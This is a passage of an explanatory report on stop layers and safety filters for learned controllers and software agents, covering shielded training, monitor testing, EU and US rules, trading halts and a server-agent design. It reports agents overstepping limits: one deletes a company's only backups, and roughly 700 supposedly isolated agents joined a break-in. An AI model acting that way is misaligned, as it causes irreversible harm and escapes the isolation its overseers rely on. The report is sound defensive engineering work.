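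The experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is, as the researchers say. Even C5 crashed about every 2.4 kilometres, so all five controllers were far worse than anything a company would put on a road, and all came from a single training run. The replay also ignored the monitor's false alarms, so the monitor could only help. It appears to have raised a false alarm on 0.4 to 1 per cent of the simulation's steps, which at ten steps per second is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. A monitor that braked that often would be unusable, and making it less sensitive would probably lower its coverage.

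### Controllers trained under a shield

Engineers often keep a shield or safety filter on while a controller learns, so that the controller's mistakes don't damage anything. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that learn to cross a small grid without slipping into lava. Those with a shield earned high rewards early and seldom broke the safety rule. The one without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but broke the rule throughout training. In *Adaptive Shielding*, unshielded agents still reached unsafe states in all but one environment after training, while the shielded agents never did.

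These are good reasons to use a shield, but they don't show that the shielded agents had learned to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses one reason they may not have. Suppose a filter lets a robot approach a wall at no more than 1 metre per second. Whether the controller asks for 1.1 or 3 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 and the controller earns the same reward, so it gets no sign that 3 is worse. The paper calls this "action aliasing".

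*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured how controllers trained with a safety filter perform without it. Three simulated robots had to cross a ten-metre arena with four obstacles. During training, the filter corrected any command that could lead to a collision. The tests without the filter ran for 300 episodes per training method. Further tests used the same controllers with 16 robots and two obstacles.

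| What the network learned from | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Its own commands, with the filter correcting them | 98.3% | 100% |
| The corrected commands only | 8.0% | 100% |
| The filter's answers in artificial near-collisions only | 0% | 2.0% |
| Corrected commands and near-collisions | 0% | 7.0% |

In the first row, all three robots in the arena reached their goals, so the controller would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only completed tasks. In the second row, the network learns from what the robots actually did, which removes the aliasing. The network still fails in a crowd because the filter prevented near-collisions, leaving hardly any in the training data.

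To fix this, the researchers generated near-collisions artificially, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the network to copy those responses. In tests with three robots, collisions fell to zero, but only 93 per cent of robots reached their goals instead of 100. The researchers also flew the resulting controllers without a filter on groups of three and five small drones. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

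They also prove a limit on how far an unfiltered robot can cross its safety margin. If *h* is the distance left before the margin, then:

*h* ≥ −*ν*/*α*

Here *ν* is the largest amount by which the controller exceeds the approach speed the filter would allow, and *α* sets how quickly that allowed speed falls near an obstacle. With *ν* at 0.1 metres per second and *α* at 2 per second, a robot that starts outside the margin never enters it by more than 5 centimetres. The proof assumes that the robot reaches each commanded speed instantly. The researchers relied on tests for robots that need time to accelerate, including those in the table.

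They wanted to remove the filter because one that coordinates 20 robots takes up a third of each control period. A stop layer for a single machine needs far less computation, so there is little reason to remove it. A controller that behaves well without the layer is still useful, because the layer can fail. But a controller that learns to copy the filter's answers also learns its errors. If the filter overestimates the available braking force, the controller learns to rely on the same wrong figure, so the two share a common cause of failure.

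*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead uses the same filter in training and in service. The controller learns to "cooperate with the filter" and to avoid unnecessary corrections. This works only while the filter stays the same, so a later change to its limits could put the controller in situations it never met in training. The filter is itself learned, so it cannot serve as a stop layer.

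A controller that relies on its stop layer also triggers it far more often. The delivery robot in the earlier example needs its stop layer about once a century, so if the layer fails on 1 demand in 100, the robot fails to stop about once in 10,000 years. If a controller trained under the layer instead leaves 98 per cent of the robot's 10 emergency stops a year to the layer, the layer acts almost 10 times a year and the robot fails to stop about once a decade.

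Designers can discourage this by reducing the controller's reward for each correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties that grew with the size of the correction often worked better than fixed penalties or none. Designers can also train the controller with a stricter limit than the stop layer will enforce in service. Either way, they should also test the controller in simulation with the layer switched off.

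### Testing the pair after every update

Engineers have to measure the controller and the stop layer together after each update, rather than reuse the layer's score with an earlier version of the controller. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing the two separately, which others often recommend.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers two useful measures for a controller paired with a monitor. The "safety gain" is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, and the "residual hazard" is how far the pair falls short of an ideal system. In Terrosi's tests with extra vehicles, the gain fell from 0.52 crashes per kilometre with C2 to 0.31 with C5. The residual hazard rose from 0.17 to 0.20, so the gain did not fall simply because C5 needed less help.

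Estimating coverage precisely takes many controller failures. If the layer stops 75 out of 100 failures, its true coverage is probably between about 66 and 83 per cent. A controller that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 needs about 100,000 simulated demands to produce 100 failures. Each new version of the controller needs a new set of failures, because it may avoid the old version's failures and fail elsewhere. Replaying the old failures is still useful for checking that old faults have not returned.

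Some evidence still holds after a controller is updated, such as a brake's measured force on a ramp or a proof, like the one for the Simplex switch, that already allows for the worst possible command. The value of *q*, the chance that a simple channel has a design fault, also holds as long as the new controller doesn't create demands outside those the channel covers. Terrosi's monitor came with no such proof, so only tests could show how effective it was. If a company plans to update its controller every month, a layer with a proof will save it a great deal of testing.

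### What the rules said in late 2026

International guidance covers the combination of a learned controller and a non-learned stop layer but doesn't yet set requirements for it. In January 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469 on AI and functional safety as a technical report, a type of document that informs designers but contains no rules to comply with. The report (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers three subjects: AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A stop layer falls under the second.

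Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC, national standards bodies finished voting on a committee draft of the third part on 11 April 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), an engineering paper from October, still describes the specification as under development.

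The hydrogen paper also explains the scheme's six usage levels. At level A1, AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and separate enough not to affect it. The paper's own system is at level D. Its AI predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread and informs the operators, while an independent shutdown system uses conventional logic. Engineers can update such an AI while the plant is running.

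A fully separate stop layer should not be enough on its own to qualify a robot's learned controller for level D. The hydrogen model only gives advice, whereas a driving controller creates the hazards that its stop layer must handle. Terrosi's results show that the controller can change how often the layer succeeds even when the two are not connected.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* will apply to new machinery in the European Union from 20 January 2027. It excludes cars and rail vehicles but covers many industrial machines, such as warehouse robots. Most machines must have an emergency stop that is available in every operating mode, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after someone has given the command. The regulation also limits outcomes, much as a stop layer does, by requiring that a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" not take the machine beyond its "defined task and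 movement space".

The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, but only those that are foreseeable when they sell it. Like FMEA, this assessment misses failures that nobody can list in advance.

Under the strictest procedure, an independent organisation, called a notified body, must always assess machine learning that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour. Ordinary safety logic and devices that detect people are in a less strict category. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers can declare for themselves that products in this category comply if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. This difference gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep neural networks out of the stop layer.

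The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear, and the regulation doesn't define it. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it includes models that stopped learning before they went into service, because their behaviour still came from training. On that reading, most neural networks in safety functions would need independent assessment, which would bring testing companies more work. A narrower reading would cover only models that go on learning in use.

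The Commission's guide may settle the question, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the machinery expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. They did not include the part on AI safety functions, whose drafting group had not yet agreed on the text.

The EU has also taken machinery and its AI safety components out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, as Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council gave its final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding safeguards to the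 machinery rules.

Their article argues for stronger protection of workers and gives the example of a forklift that uses AI to decide when to apply its emergency brake. The AI fails to recognise a person who steps out from behind some boxes, and no record shows why. The machinery regulation will already require manufacturers of self-evolving machines to enable recording of such safety decisions and keep the data for a year. But a plain distance sensor connected to the brake might have prevented the accident, which a record can only help explain afterwards.

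## Stopping a software agent

A software agent is a program in which a learned controller, usually a large language model, carries out a task by operating computers. It may read error logs, run commands, send emails or pay invoices, and chooses each step itself. Its stop layer needs mostly the same parts as a tram's. The sensor measures what the agent has done to other systems, and the trigger is again a person or a fixed rule. Instead of an energy source, the layer needs authority, meaning an account that can shut the agent out without the agent's cooperation.

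The actuator is harder to find in a software agent than in a tram. A tram does harm by moving, so a brake on its wheels can prevent nearly all of that harm. An agent can do harm through any service that accepts its commands, and its work can continue after it is switched off. Suppose an agent schedules a job on a database server to delete old files every midnight. At noon someone notices that the agent has chosen the wrong files and switches it off. The server still runs the job at midnight, because the job doesn't depend on the agent.

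### Actions that nobody can undo

Halting an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information it has gathered during the task, which its operator can always roll back to an earlier point, and the changes it has made to the outside world, some of which are impractical to reverse. Whether an action can be reversed depends largely on the agent's tools, so designers can sort its possible actions before it starts. Reading a log changes nothing and renaming a file is easy to reverse, but nobody can reliably recall an email.

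*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of any file, setting or database record before the agent overwrites or deletes it, much as databases keep logs for undoing failed changes. This works only for things the system controls, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach outside it. A saved copy also doesn't help if the agent publishes a customer list, because publishing the list doesn't change it and there is nothing to restore.

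A stop can also interrupt a job at a bad moment. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's database to a new server and has switched over half of the shop's programs. If it stops there, some orders go to the old copy and others to the new one, and the two differ more every minute. Like the humanoid robot that must kneel before it loses power, this agent needs a short hand-written routine that completes or reverses the current step. If that routine fails, someone must still be able to cut the agent off and repair the database.

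### Candidates for the friction brake

The table compares five ways to stop an agent. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that a service checks before it carries out a command.

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it may share with the agent | Harm the stop may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or network access | The agent's computer, or its link to others | Jobs and copies of the agent on other machines | The network, if the cut-off command travels over it | Half-finished changes; other programs on the same machine stop too |
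| Revoking credentials | New commands to every service that checks them | Jobs already started; open connections that services don't recheck | The login system, if the agent can change it | Locks out other programs that use the same credentials |
| Hard spending or rate limits | Actions above the limit | Harmful actions below the limit | The counter, if the agent reports its own actions | Blocks a burst of useful work, such as an urgent repair |
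| Approval for irreversible steps | Each listed step, until a person agrees | Everything not on the list | The agent's own description of the step | Delay, which matters in an emergency |
| Restoring a saved state | Nothing, but it undoes changes to the saved data | The agent itself, and effects elsewhere | The storage for the copies, if the agent can reach it | Loses legitimate work done since the copy |

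Revoking an agent's credentials comes closest to a friction brake, provided that the services the agent acts on are what refuse its commands. Revocation then blocks commands where they would do harm, whatever the agent's reason for issuing them. Jobs that are already running have to be stopped separately. If every job the agent starts carries the agent's identity, an ordinary program can find and end those jobs.

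An agent's credentials can also be fail-safe. Suppose each one expires after five minutes unless a separate program renews it. If that program crashes or loses its connection, the agent loses access within five minutes, much as a train brakes when its brake pipe loses pressure.

The equivalent of a stopping distance is the number of actions the agent can still complete:

*N* = *rτ* + *n*

Here *r* is the highest rate at which services accept the agent's actions, *τ* is the time from the first harmful action until the services refuse any more, and *n* is the number of actions already waiting in a queue. If an agent deletes one file a second, an operator takes 15 minutes to notice, and the credentials keep working for another five, the agent deletes 1,200 files. A limit of one deletion a minute reduces that to 20, much as a lower speed shortens a train's stopping distance on a hill.

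A rate limit does little to stop a single command that deletes a whole database. For such commands, the agent should either lack permission or need a person's approval. That approval should lapse if the facts change. In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a $7,200 revision stops a payment that the system had allowed.

### Trading halts

For decades, financial exchanges have used fixed rules to stop other people's software from trading. Trading programs send in orders, and the exchange matches buyers with sellers. Every trade on the exchange depends on this matching, so the exchange can stop all the programs from trading there at once by halting it. It doesn't need to know how any program makes its decisions.

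On 6 May 2010, during the "flash crash", the price of the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an automatic rule then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The rule is meant to interrupt chain reactions among stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Afterwards the selling eased and the price stabilised.

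CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause led to that day's recovery. The timing supports this, but this was a single event, and the exchange was judging its own safeguard. FIA, a futures industry body, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

The pause also covered only one contract. Shares kept trading on other exchanges, some for a penny. CME Group called for common rules on cancelling clearly mistaken trades, so even with the pause, markets needed a separate way to undo completed trades.

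US share markets also have a halt that covers every exchange. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* gives the thresholds as falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third ends the day's trading. These halts occurred four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges studied them at the regulator's request in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

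Two other studies partly disagree about the halts' effects. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest. WFE, the exchanges' international federation, found that prices stabilised on average and selling pressure eased. It also found that traders tended to hold back when they expected a halt, rather than rush to sell (a "magnet effect").

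Four halts in one month are too few to show whether markets would have recovered as well without them. They are better evidence that a fixed rule can stop a large amount of software that the rule's operators did not write. The first of these studies found that exchanges reopened at significantly different times, so a company that stops an agent on many machines should expect them to restart at different times too, and plan the order.

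### An agent that maintains servers

Suppose a company has 200 servers and an agent that installs updates, restarts failed programs and frees disk space. The designer of the agent's stop layer starts by listing the harms to prevent, such as losing the last good backup, taking too many servers out of service or opening a private database to the internet. In the safe state, the agent can issue no new commands, its unfinished jobs have ended, and the servers keep serving customers. Switching off all 200 servers would stop the agent, but it would also cut off those customers. A server halfway through an update either finishes it or returns to the previous version.

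The trigger acts on measurements from the servers and the storage service, never on the agent's own reports. It could revoke the agent's credentials when three servers go down within 20 minutes, or when the agent deletes more than 20 files in an hour. The engineer on call can also stop the agent with a button.

These rules work only if the agent has a speed limit. If it can update at most one server every five minutes, updating all 200 takes about 17 hours. An update that prevents servers from restarting would disable three of them before the trigger acts, or four if the next update has already begun. If the agent could update all 200 at once, the trigger would act only after every server had received the faulty update.

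The layer's authority comes from an administrator account that the agent can't change, on a computer outside the 200. An agent that maintains servers can easily end up maintaining the one that runs its stop layer, and a routine update could then disable the layer by accident. The login system and the backup store should be off limits to the agent for the same reason, and the store should refuse to delete any backup less than 30 days old, whoever asks. Any engineer on call should be able to stop the agent without a second person, but restarting it should require two people and a known cause for the stop.

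For a monthly proof test, the company can set aside ten spare servers and give the agent a long job that spreads across them. An engineer triggers the stop halfway through, then checks from the servers' side that they reject every credential the agent holds and that none of its jobs is still running. If the agent has 12 credentials and the stop procedure revokes 11, a test that tries only one will probably miss the one that still works. The engineer also records how long the servers kept accepting commands after the stop, and restores a backup onto an empty machine to confirm that the backup works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents communicated with one another in July 2026 and that about 700 of them took part in a break-in. The test should therefore also check that the agent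 is as separate from other systems as its designers believe.

### Asking other models for permission

Limits and triggers can't test whether a particular deletion is sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space and finds a folder of backups named "active". It takes the name to mean backups still in progress and deletes them, but they are the only backups the company can use to restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access checks allow it.

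In He and Yu's design, the agent submits each change in a fixed format with its evidence. A panel of two, four or seven language models then votes on it, with larger panels for riskier changes. The members come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and some can veto a change. A final gate of ordinary code checks the signatures on the votes and carries out the change only if the result meets the threshold. Votes typically took 1.5 to 4.1 seconds. He and Yu prefer the panel to human review because people who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly.

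Tests of the panel used scenarios generated from templates, some modelled on public incidents. The main results cover 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, each run five times.

| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

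Suppose the server agent proposes 1,000 changes a month and 10 are unsafe. At these rates, the fixed rules would approve three or four unsafe changes every month, and the mixed panel would approve about one every three years. The panel using one model did no better than the agent checking its own work. This fits Knight and Leveson's finding, cited by He and Yu, that separately written programs share mistakes. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated failures, the mixed panel approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes, or nearly one a month in this example.

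The 0.3 per cent is probably optimistic. It amounts to about two approvals in 600 runs, but those runs repeat only 120 scenarios, so a true rate of 1 or 2 per cent is hard to rule out. He and Yu also wrote the scenarios and decided which were unsafe. A real agent's unsafe proposals may be harder to spot, because a capable model has already selected them as the right actions.

The mixed panel may be a useful extra check, but it isn't a friction brake. Because it relies on learned judgement, nobody can list the changes it will wrongly approve. In the earlier bound for two channels, its chance of being imperfect, *q*, is close to 1. The panel gets a separate snapshot of the servers, but it also reads evidence that the agent collected, so a log entry that misled the agent may also mislead the panel. The models' suppliers can change them at any time, so He and Yu recommend remeasuring the failure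 rates regularly. The panel judges only new proposals, so it can't end a job that is already running.

The final gate is closer to a brake because it blocks any change that lacks valid votes. He and Yu acknowledge that an approved change can still be unsafe.

A gate can also work without any learned judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes one with a finite list of action types and a fixed function that allows or denies each request. The paper proves that if the function is correct and every action must pass through the gate, nothing the language model writes can cause a denied action to happen. The proof doesn't cover harmful actions that the rules allow.

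Fixed rules can be stronger than the 34.7 per cent in the table suggests. He and Yu's rules used only the request and its labels. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also look up the relevant records before each change, for example to check whether an airline booking is eligible for cancellation, and they use no other model. On a benchmark of airline tasks, they corrected a meaningful share of the cases in which the agent would have silently left wrong data behind. The improvement appeared again in a separate set of tests.

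For the server agent, a rule that at least one usable backup must remain would block the deletion, however the agent interpreted the word "active". But the rule has to test whether backups are usable. In He and Yu's sample request, a condition called "active-restores-exist" counts the storage volumes labelled as backups. Deleting every file inside those volumes would leave the count unchanged, so the condition would still hold with no backups left. Counting the backups that a separate machine has recently restored would be better.

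### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that, "as appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. It doesn't define the safe state, set a time limit or require the button to work independently of the AI. A button that relies on the agent to stop itself might therefore satisfy the wording, but it would be a poor stop layer.

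The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union postponed it in the 2026 Digital Omnibus. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

A system in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

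The example server agent is probably outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, because it directly protects people and equipment. AI that manages repair requests or predicts network load is not high-risk. None of the examples is an agent that can take servers out of service, and the Commission's guidelines on safety components are still a draft. A company that runs critical infrastructure should therefore get advice before relying on the exemption.

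On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require a stop function for the largest AI systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by late November, when *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Lieu wanted a vote before the newly elected Congress takes over.

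The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, and companies that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

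The bill recognises that a stop can do harm, and would require the Secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the model down or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. But the stop would happen at the company that supplies the model. If the server agent used that model, an order to shut it down would halt the agent in the middle of an update, along with every other customer's agent. Any jobs the server agent had already started on the servers would keep running, and the company that owns the servers would still need its own way to end them.
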